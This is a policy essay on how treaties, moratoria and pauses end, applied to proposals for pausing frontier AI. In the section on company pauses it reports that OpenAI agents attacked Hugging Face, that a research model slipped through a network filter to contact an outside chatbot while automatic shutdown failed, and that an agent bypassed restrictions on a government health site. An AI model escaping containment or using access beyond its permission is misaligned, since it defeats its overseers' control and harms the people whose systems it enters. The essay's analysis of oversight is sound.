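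The treaty has kept almost all its members since then, although North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The side promises have been less successful. A treaty banning all nuclear tests was finished in 1996, as planned, but has never entered into force, and the 2015 review conference failed because of a dispute over the Middle East zone. The non-nuclear states had used the approaching expiry date to obtain concessions, but once the treaty had no expiry date, they had no comparable way to insist on them.

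In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded films and software. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) describes how they normally renewed this moratorium at their ministerial conferences, about every two years. It lapsed after the conferences of 1999 and 2003 broke down over other issues, but the members later restored it, the first time retrospectively. The lapses did little harm because few products were delivered digitally at the time and nobody was disputing the duties.

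As digital trade grew, several developing countries began to worry about lost tariff revenue. Renewal required consensus, so any member could also use its consent as leverage in other negotiations. In 2022 India, Indonesia, South Africa and others threatened to block the extension. The members agreed that the moratorium would end by 31 March 2024 unless they decided otherwise. In 2024 they set a new end date of 31 March 2026 or the next conference, whichever came first, without mentioning renewal.

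That conference, in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended on 30 March 2026 without an agreement, and the moratorium expired. By then almost everyone wanted some extension. Jose reports that Brazil and Türkiye would accept two years, while the United States, which had first asked for a permanent ban, wanted nearly five. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Türkiye for blocking a deal that 164 members supported. But the United States could also have saved the moratorium by accepting the shorter term. The dispute resembles Fearon's model, in which two states both want a deal but each holds out for the version it prefers.

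Türkiye dropped its objection in May, but Brazil did not (Geneva Watch, *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting*, 2026). The members still had no decision in October (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*), and their next ministerial conference is not until 2028. Meanwhile, 23 members, including the United States, Britain and Japan, have agreed not to charge one another such duties (Farge, *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties*, 2026). A partly overlapping group of 67 plans to put into effect a broader e-commerce agreement that would permanently ban duties among its parties. The United States disputes the right of the WTO's director-general to act as that agreement's official depositary (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*, 2026).

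The practical damage is small so far, because charging duties on a download is difficult and no member did it even when the ban was only a political promise. Still, 28 years of renewals did not guarantee another. Renewal had been easy while little depended on the ban, but more came to depend on it as the technology grew.

### The sunsets in the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, had more end dates than any of these agreements. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231.

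The limits in the Iran nuclear deal ended in stages. Some end dates were counted from the deal's adoption in October 2015 and others from January 2016, when both sides began to carry it out. *Iran Nuclear Timeline* (2018), from the American law firm Arent Fox, and *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*, from the United States Institute of Peace, give many of the dates below.

| Date | What would end |
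|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN embargo on conventional arms |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on ballistic missiles |
| October 2025 | The remaining UN measures, and the right to restore the old sanctions |
| January 2026 | Main limits on the number and type of centrifuges enriching uranium |
| January 2031 | Caps on enrichment (3.67 percent) and on the uranium stockpile (300 kilograms), and the ban on enriching at the underground Fordow plant |
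| January 2036 | Monitoring of centrifuge production |
| January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium ore |

The negotiators designed the early limits around breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials put it at two to three months. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, lists a breakout time of at least a year among the deal's limits. That margin would shrink as the limits on centrifuges ended. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Timeline*, by year eight Iran could build and stockpile centrifuges up to 17 times as efficient as those it was running. By year ten it could run as many as it liked at Natanz, its main plant.

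American and Israeli critics objected that these dates did not depend on Iran's behaviour. They argued that Iran could comply, wait, and then build a large enrichment industry with international permission and without sanctions. Its breakout time would be very short, leaving other governments little warning.

Supporters replied that Iran would not have signed a permanent version, and that a decade or more of tight limits was better than none. They noted that the deal also included permanent promises, such as Iran's pledge in *The Final Deal* (2015) never to seek nuclear weapons. The other parties would have years to negotiate a successor, and could still impose sanctions if Iran rushed towards a bomb after 2031. The two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen before the limits expired. The sunsets would do no harm if Iran's government became less hostile, or if its neighbours and the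 great powers agreed on further limits. Otherwise they would only postpone the problem, and when it returned, Iran would have a stronger industry and a healthier economy.

In January 2018 President Trump demanded that the limits in the Iran nuclear deal never expire. American and European diplomats spent several months drafting a supplementary agreement but could not agree on the sunsets. On 8 May Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, calling the sunset provisions unacceptable and objecting that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the region. The deal had no withdrawal clause or notice period, and the US government treated it as a political commitment that a president could end at will. The United States restored its sanctions in two steps, in August and November.

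International inspectors confirmed that Iran stayed within the limits for another year, but it began to exceed them in 2019. By April 2021, in the deal's sixth year, it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent that weapons designers prefer. The deal would have forbidden enrichment to 60 percent until year 15.

When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, the first sunset was more than two years away and the caps on enrichment had almost 13 years to run. But the sunsets gave the deal's opponents their best argument, since a government that expects an agreement to fail in year ten has less reason to accept its burdens in year three. This is a political form of the last-round problem. Yet leaving brought forward the danger that critics had feared. Waiting would have kept the caps in place while the parties looked for an extension, although nobody can know whether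 Iran would have agreed to one.

### The snapback

The deal's negotiators foresaw that Iran might cheat and that Russia or China might then veto new UN sanctions, so they gave each party a right, known as the snapback, to bring back the old ones. A party had to notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", and the council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, six earlier resolutions came back into force automatically. A veto could therefore block continued relief but not the return of sanctions.

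If nobody had used the snapback by 18 October 2025, it would expire along with the six resolutions. The United States tried to use it in 2020, but nearly all the other members of the council rejected the attempt, arguing that a country that had left the deal could not invoke its terms. That left Britain, France and Germany (the E3) as the only parties likely to use it.

The E3 waited until the last few months. In June 2025 Israel fought a 12-day war with Iran, the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran restricted inspections. In July the E3 offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its highly enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran did not accept. Because the procedure took 30 days, the E3 had to start it by about 18 September to finish before the deadline. The E3 (2025) sent their notification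 on 28 August.

On 19 September the council voted on continuing the relief, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later Russia and China proposed a delay until 18 April 2026, and nine members voted against that too (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

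Russia and China argued that the E3 had no right to do this. China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal, which had deprived Iran of the economic benefits it was promised and, in China's view, left it no choice but to reduce its compliance. Russia accused the E3 of violating the deal themselves. The British representative answered that the resolution required only a notification from a party that believed there was significant non-performance. Britain had the stronger case on the text, since the procedure did not depend on who had broken the deal first. China's point explains how the deal collapsed better than it supports the claim that the E3 had lost their right.

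Governments still disagreed after the vote about whether the sanctions were in force. Iran, Russia and China hold that the snapback was void and that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October. The E3 governments replied in their *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) that the completed snapback had cancelled the expiry date, so the old sanctions bind every UN member.

That disagreement has weakened enforcement. A panel of experts was supposed to resume monitoring when the sanctions returned, but the Security Council never agreed on its members. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The same month, the UN's nuclear inspectorate referred Iran to the council for the first time in 20 years. The committee responsible for the sanctions could not function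 at the time, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026). The United States then began to seek a new monitoring body outside these arrangements.

The split also complicates a settlement. The United States and Iran fought another war in 2026, which lasted more than three months and ended with a memorandum on 14 June. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) explains that the economic relief Iran wanted depended partly on the same divided council.

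The deadline changed how both sides behaved well before it arrived. If the snapback had been permanent, the E3 could have kept it in reserve during the talks. Because it expired in October, they had to use it in September or lose it. Iran had little to gain from agreeing to an extension, since the threat would disappear if it waited. Once the E3 sent their notification, the position reversed, and Iran needed the council to act. A right to punish violations should therefore last at least as long as the limits it protects. In this deal, the right was set to expire more than five years before the caps on enrichment would end.

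### What separated the outcomes

The clearest difference between these cases is what happened if the parties could not agree on anything new.

| Case | Result if the parties agreed on nothing new | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon ban, 1899 | The ban ended | It lapsed; few great powers joined the renewal |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Each side was free to resume | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
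| New START | The treaty ended | It ended without a successor |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Scientists had no agreed way to resume | Guidelines replaced the pause |
| Gain-of-function pause | The pause continued | A review process replaced it |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A majority could still choose its next term | It became permanent |
| WTO moratorium | The moratorium ended | It survived until one renewal failed |
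| Iran snapback | The right to restore sanctions ended | The E3 used it while they could |

When a limit expired by default, its opponents only had to wait or refuse to extend it, but when a pause continued by default, the people most eager to resume had to help write acceptable rules first. The voting rule also mattered. A majority could extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a few holdouts could not end it, whereas a single member could end the WTO moratorium.

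A limit that continues by default can outlast its usefulness, as in any rigid agreement. The balloon ban is still formally in force and does no harm, but an obsolete compute cap would be harmful.

The parties also used their time differently. Berg and his colleagues asked for a committee and a meeting when they asked for the pause, and the meeting had a draft system of precautions to debate. The negotiators in Geneva worked for nearly three years but could not agree on how to inspect a test ban. The United States and Russia held no talks on a successor treaty in New START's final year. None of these limits led to lasting rules without such work, but the work was not always enough, as in Geneva. The two pauses that produced new rules were also the only two in which the participants were mostly scientists rather than rival governments, and eight cases are too few to separate the effect of the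 work from that of the setting.

Readiness to resume can undermine a pause in its last months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) describes the same danger for a fixed limit on AI, because developers who expected it to lapse could spend the remaining time preparing to scale up. But states that are not ready to resume may be too afraid of a sudden violation to accept any limit. When the US Senate considered the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, American military leaders supported it on condition that the country keep its laboratories strong and remain able to resume such tests promptly. They wanted these safeguards because the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961, and with them they could accept a ban that has lasted ever since.

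## How should a pause on AI development end?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter about AI. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. But the letter did not assign anyone to decide when the protocols were good enough for training to resume. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 had asked for a committee and a meeting to settle that kind of question.

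No leading laboratory paused, and no government forced one to. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI published policies on which dangerous capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the letter came too early. He argued in September 2026 that the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents or deceive people, and that studying their alignment risks was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria (Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). If he is right, a full six-month pause in 2023 could have taught researchers little.

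### Pauses inside companies

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026. The first pause followed an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.)

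During this period OpenAI more strictly isolated programs written by its models, cut riskier jobs off from the internet and monitored far more of its training. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computation as the work it covered. Staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false. Jobs resumed one at a time as they met the new standard, and the largest planned training run stayed on hold while OpenAI gathered evidence from smaller ones.

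The new safeguards failed about a month later. On 20 September a research model found a gap in the filter on internet address look-ups and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

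OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said it would resume after validating its fixes and completing more adversarial testing, and that it would replace the model involved with one from a new training run. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

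OpenAI resumed work on 1 October, with added safeguards and no internet access for frontier training. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. But KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI both set the conditions for resuming and judged that it had met them. That is workable for a company pausing on its own, but a rival government would be unlikely to accept such a judgement.

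Anthropic has instead adopted a fixed-length delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) promised that the company would not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Amodei also wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Separately, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

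Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a 14-day wait is far too short. Suppose AI escapes human control after six more generations of Anthropic's models, and no progress happens during the waits. Six waits would then delay the loss of control by 84 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay whatever its competitors do.

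In his essay, Amodei presents the 14-day wait as an experiment and a first small step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time. He considers a full pause infeasible, and also undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. This is a reason not to stop alone for years, but it does little to justify choosing 14 days. OpenAI took 11 days to deal with one known failure, and outside evaluators still reported new weaknesses three weeks later. If testers found something alarming on day 13, the promise as worded would still lapse the next day.

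### What could end an international pause

Finke asks how governments should end a limit they have agreed on together, assuming a cap on training compute between the NATO countries and China. A relaxation condition loosens an agreement's limits once it is met, in this case by raising the cap a step. Finke found little precedent in the arms control and environmental treaties surveyed. They mostly set out how a single state may leave, and none names an achievement that would end the whole treaty.

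Finke proposes four tests for a relaxation condition:

- Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether the risks have really fallen, even when companies are trying to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI are trying to block it.
- Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met, from evidence that all the parties trust.
- Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom a government keeps to act on its own changing view of AI.
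- Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

The first two often conflict. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but that doesn't show whether development is safe. A fixed date also gives lobbyists a target, although Finke thinks a fixed term could serve as a stopgap while the parties work on something better. A vote is almost as easy to check, but it shows what governments want, which may depend more on their economies or rivals than on the risk.

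Expert consensus is a more direct test of whether the agreement is still needed. Governments could ask a council of AI safety experts to compare the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and lift the cap once the agreement no longer reduced that chance much. (Finke's wording would end the agreement if the risk were substantially lower with it than without it, which must be a slip.) But a government that cared more about mass unemployment than the council did, or was more willing to take risks, would resent having handed over the decision.

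The council could instead judge progress on specific safety problems. It could require mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements, though many developers consider this intractable. It could also require that researchers be able to explain a capable model's outputs through a complete set of features they understand. The most practical option is to pay skilled testers to try to make a system produce harmful output. Finke describes one such trial, in which no tester broke through on all ten test cases in about 3,000 hours of combined effort. A council relying on that result would have judged the system safe, but several people broke through on all ten within five days when the developers opened the challenge to the public.

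An absence of incidents is weaker evidence than it seems, because under the agreement only systems the cap allows can cause incidents. Someone who wanted the cap to stay could also cause an incident deliberately, and those who want it lifted have an incentive to hide incidents. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June 2026 and that the authorities did not hear of it until September. A condition requiring three months without a known incident could have been met during that time.

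The parties could also lift the cap for a single, jointly run AI project while keeping it for everyone else. This would end the race between companies, but the project would still need its own rules on when to go ahead. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in place by staying out.

Finally, the parties could agree to write the conditions for ending the pause later. Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before they accepted binding cuts. Because AI moves much faster, Finke would have the limits apply from the start and let the parties decide later how to relax them.

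The table gives Finke's grades. Expert consensus comes under progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's readiness for advanced AI.

| Way of ending the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Joint AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
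| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A set end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal by one state after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These grades are one author's judgement, and some are debatable. Absence of incidents gets a medium grade for accuracy, although Finke doubts that it shows unrestricted development would be safe. Its high grade for verifiability also looks too high given the Australian case. For an agreement with no relaxation condition, precedent is rated medium in the table but low in the text.

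Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Progress in preparedness is the only graded option with high accuracy, so it ranks as the strongest. Finke still recommends waiting to set the conditions for ending the pause, because nobody yet knows how to specify adequate preparedness. Nobody can grade the accuracy of conditions that do not exist, so the case for waiting depends on whether the parties would ever agree on good ones.

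### Five years to write the conditions

Under Finke's recommendation, the cap lasts five years. During that time, the parties set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The conditions need the parties' approval. If the parties cannot agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Finke would also let parties withdraw on four months' notice.

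The scheme gives somebody the job of preparing for the end of the pause, which the 2023 letter did not. It also lets the organisation learn from several years under the cap before it commits to a test. Because governments have to approve the conditions, they are also more likely to sign.

The main weakness of Finke's proposal is that a deadlock would presumably end the agreement. Finke does not directly address what happens if the parties can agree on neither conditions nor an extension, but the agreement is meant to end after five years. A government that wanted to resume unrestricted training could then do so by rejecting every draft and refusing the extension, much as New START expired once its only extension had run out.

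A simple bargaining example shows how much the outcome depends on the default, meaning the level of restriction that applies if talks fail. Suppose the parties can choose any level from 0 (no limits) to 10 (the full cap). State A would like 2 and State B would like 8. Each accepts any proposal that is at least as close to its preferred level as the default is.

| If the talks fail | Where A and B can settle |
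|---|---|
| The cap expires (0) | Between 2 and 4 |
| The cap continues in full (10) | Between 6 and 8 |
| The organisation's draft takes effect (say 5) | 5 |

If the cap expires by default, state A rejects anything stricter than 4 because it would rather have no limits. If the cap continues by default, state B rejects anything looser than 6. Each state wants the same thing in both cases, and only the result of a deadlock differs.

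Suppose a capability surprise in year four convinces A that it could win the race, so it no longer wants any limits. If the limits expire by default, A will reject every proposal and wait. If they continue by default, A has to negotiate, withdraw openly or cheat, which gives the other parties a better chance of seeing what A is doing and responding before the limits are gone. The default matters much less if the surprise frightens both states, since both will then want to keep strict limits.

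Continuing the pause also has risks. A government that expected B to block every relaxation might not join, and one that had already joined might leave or cheat. A state that was behind might drag out the talks while it caught up, since a cap on computation reduces the leader's advantage in chips.

The same difficulty affects a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Development would resume, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. China could prolong such a pause by continuing the talks without reaching a deal, so someone would have to decide when the talks had failed.

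Under the compromise in the table's last row, the organisation's draft takes effect unless the parties agree on something else. Neither state could then gain by stalling, and both would have a reason to help write a sensible draft. But the organisation would have great power, and the parties would probably fight over who ran it instead. Finke requires the parties' approval to guard against conditions that are too lax or too strict, and suggests a milder change that would let a chosen subset of the parties approve the conditions. A single holdout could then no longer block them, but if it was one of the two leading AI powers, the others could hardly go ahead without it.

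Five years is also a long time to leave the cap unchanged. Finke acknowledges that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under the cap, but the scheme covers only when to raise it. After a surprise like the one in the invented case, the parties would need to lower the cap.

### Limits that last until someone proves the case

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty of unlimited duration. According to Finke, their suggested conditions for ending it include an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. If governments cannot agree whether these conditions hold, the limits stay. Those who want to resume development must therefore make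 the case for it, whereas under Finke's scheme those who want to keep the limits must win agreement every few years.

A public statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 sets a similar burden of proof. Its signatories, among them Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Finke's four tests do not include public support. Such support bears on whether anyone has the right to impose the remaining risk on everyone else, though it is not evidence that a system is safe.

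The statement was a short public appeal and did not need to specify who would measure either condition, but a treaty would. Its drafters would have to decide how many scientists could dissent from a "broad" consensus, whether scientists employed by AI companies counted, and which countries' publics to poll. Finke notes that most countries have little polling on limits to AI, and a poll in China might not persuade Americans, or the reverse.

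Finke suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the main risks and the most promising remedies, but expects that a survey now would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. If so, a ban that could end only once there was scientific consensus would have no foreseeable end. Many supporters of a ban would accept that, but a government that expects large economic gains from AI might refuse to sign.

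## Can the rules be updated without anyone leaving?

The two states in the invented case could save their agreement by lowering their cap below what the feared system now needs. If both want the change, they can agree on it in an afternoon, although their legislatures may have to approve it. In an agreement with a hundred members, much more depends on whose consent the text requires.

### Amendment and ratification

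Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment to a treaty with many parties binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The rest remain bound by the old text. Acceptance usually means ratification, which often requires a vote in the national legislature.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has had five amendments. By September 2007, 186 of the 191 parties had ratified the first, from 1990, but only 132 had ratified the fourth, from 1999, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007). The last ratifications came in 2014. The parties talked for six years before they agreed, in 2015, even to work towards the fifth, the Kigali Amendment, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Ozone Timeline*. They adopted it in October 2016, and it took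 effect in January 2019.

Ozone policy can work even if some countries adopt new rules late, because a small country that keeps using an old refrigerant does little damage. Late adoption is a bigger problem under an AI cap, because a state still under the old cap could lawfully train a system that the others changed the rules to prevent.

Some lawyers would start with a broad convention and leave the specific limits to later agreements, called protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think this may be the most workable form for a global AI treaty, because states could join before settling the details. They concede that protocols can take a very long time. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after, though the Montreal Protocol took effect within four months of its parent convention. They propose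 listing the required protocols in the convention, perhaps with deadlines, and writing firm obligations into it wherever states already agree.

### Faster cuts under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol also has a quicker procedure, called adjustment, for chemicals it already covers. The parties can use it to change how much of a chemical countries may produce or consume, and by when. Under *Article 2*, in UNEP's text, it works as follows:

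1. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
3. The adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice of the decision. Nobody has to ratify it.

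In 2007 the parties used adjustment to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants that had replaced more harmful ones. The United States submitted its proposal on 14 March, as EPA's *Montreal Protocol Amendments* records, just in time for the meeting that opened on 17 September. China objected that substitutes were lacking and that a faster phase-out would hurt its economy, and several developing countries said they would need money. By the end of the week the parties had agreed that developing countries would freeze HCFC production in 2013 instead of 2016. The change took effect in 2008.

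Other adjustments took effect about as quickly. One adopted in December 1995 was in force for all parties by August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The latest, which the Canada Treaty Series published as *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2023), took effect a little over seven months after it was adopted in Quito in 2018.

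Developing countries had reasons to accept a rule that could bind them against their will. Originally, the majority needed for an adjustment had to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the chemicals, which gave the heaviest users great influence. A later amendment published by UNEP replaced that test with the two separate majorities. Richer countries also pay into a fund that covers developing countries' extra costs of complying. An AI agreement could easily copy the voting rule, but money would do less to persuade a great power to accept losing a military advantage.

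Adjustment has two limitations that matter for AI. A change normally takes at least a year from proposal to effect because of the two six-month periods, and that is a long time at the pace METR has measured. Adjustment also cannot add a new chemical. The parties needed the Kigali Amendment to control HFCs, which industry had adopted as substitutes because they do not destroy ozone, but which warm the climate. Lowering a compute cap resembles an adjustment, while extending the agreement to a new kind of AI that needed little computation would be more like adding a chemical.

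### Technical changes, reviews and new pledges

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, separates amendments from technical changes. An amendment fails if a single party votes against it, and otherwise takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. Changes to the annexes are easier if they are purely administrative or technical. The convention's Executive Council has 90 days to examine a proposed change. If the Council recommends it, the parties have another 90 days to object, and it is approved if none does. The change then normally takes effect 180 days after the official notice of approval, so the whole process takes about a year. If a party objects, the decision passes to the full conference, which can approve the change by a two-thirds vote.

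The first changes to the convention's list of chemicals took longer. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and that October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents to the list. The conference approved additions by consensus in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020. Novichok weapons were already illegal because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but the delay left a gap in declarations and inspections. If a compute cap becomes outdated, no such general ban applies unless the drafters included one.

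Scheduled review conferences require less of the parties and achieve less. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years to try to agree on how to apply it, but they have never amended the text. Because they decide by consensus, one government can block the outcome, as Russia did in 2022. A review conference can draw attention to a problem, but it cannot lower a binding cap unless the treaty gives it that power.

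The Paris Agreement on climate change avoids the need for other countries' consent by letting each country set its own target. Every five years, after a worldwide review of progress, governments must submit new pledges that go further than their previous ones. The agreement does not legally oblige them to achieve these pledges, yet only 13 of 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline for the latest round. Five years is too long for AI. The voluntary design is a more basic problem, because a state has little reason to pledge a lower cap unless its rival accepts one too.

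### Two drafts for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIRI, proposes an AI treaty with a much faster procedure than any of these. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. A technical body led by a Director-General would propose changes to thresholds and definitions. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee that body, and each Council member would have a veto.

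If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, without asking anyone. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft contains the same emergency power but a different Council, whose 15 members decide by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have guaranteed seats but no veto. If the Council could not reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, it would vote. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough.

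The drafts differ most on amendments. The book draft's *Article XIV* requires every party to accept an amendment, with no negative votes. But it also has a quicker route, much like the one for technical changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the Council recommends an amendment, the amendment passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
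|---|---|---|
| Urgent change to a threshold | Director-General alone, for 30 days | Director-General alone, for 30 days |
| Keeping the change after that | All Council members (at first, the US and China) | A majority of the Council members voting |
| Amending the articles | All Council members | All parties, or a Council recommendation that no party rejects within 90 days |
| Review conference | Every three years | Every three years |

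On paper, either agreement could respond to a capability surprise within a day, without waiting for its review conference. It is less certain that the response would last. If the surprise frightened both Washington and Beijing, they would presumably confirm the lower threshold. But if one of them thought the new method gave it a lead, it could wait 30 days and use its veto, and the old threshold would return. The draft also gives Council members a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but doesn't make clear whether they could use it during the 30 days.

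The book's version would prevent one country from restoring the old threshold alone. It would also let ten or so governments impose a limit on American or Chinese companies even if the companies' own government objected. A great power might refuse to join on those terms, or leave the first time it lost an important vote.

Scher and colleagues include two safeguards that need no update. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list and would need written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. A newly discovered method could not be used in large runs until somebody approved it, and either country could stop a worrying run by withholding permission. Under the book's version, a run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline.

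### Changing the number and enforcing it

A new threshold helps only once inspectors can enforce it, which could take months. Both drafts leave groups of chips unmonitored up to the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. A group of that size performs about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed. It would need two years to complete a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP, which is why the drafters consider small groups tolerable.

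Suppose someone finds the hundredfold saving from the invented case. A system that used to take 10^24 FLOP to train now takes 10^22, and the unmonitored chips can train it in about a week. It also no longer exceeds the threshold for approval, so the list of techniques and the inspectors' signatures don't apply. The Director-General could lower that threshold at once, and could also reduce the number of chips that people may keep unmonitored. But to make the run take two years again, that limit would have to fall to about a sixth of one H100. Governments would then have to find and register chips one by one. The book's version gives them 120 days just to gather the larger groups of chips when the treaty begins.

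The hundredfold saving is a severe test. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year, so a hundredfold saving would equal more than four years of progress arriving at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brought a saving of about 7.2-fold. After a jump of that size, the unmonitored chips would still need more than three months for the same run, giving the governments some time to act. The drafters also want to ban research that produces such savings. But they warn in their commentary that a major innovation could come with little notice, and lowering the threshold could not make a published method secret again.

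### Who consented to the new rule?

The main objection to fast updating is that it moves power from legislatures to a small council. If a parliament ratifies a cap of 10^24 FLOP and the council later lowers it to 10^22, companies and universities must obey a limit that no elected body has approved.

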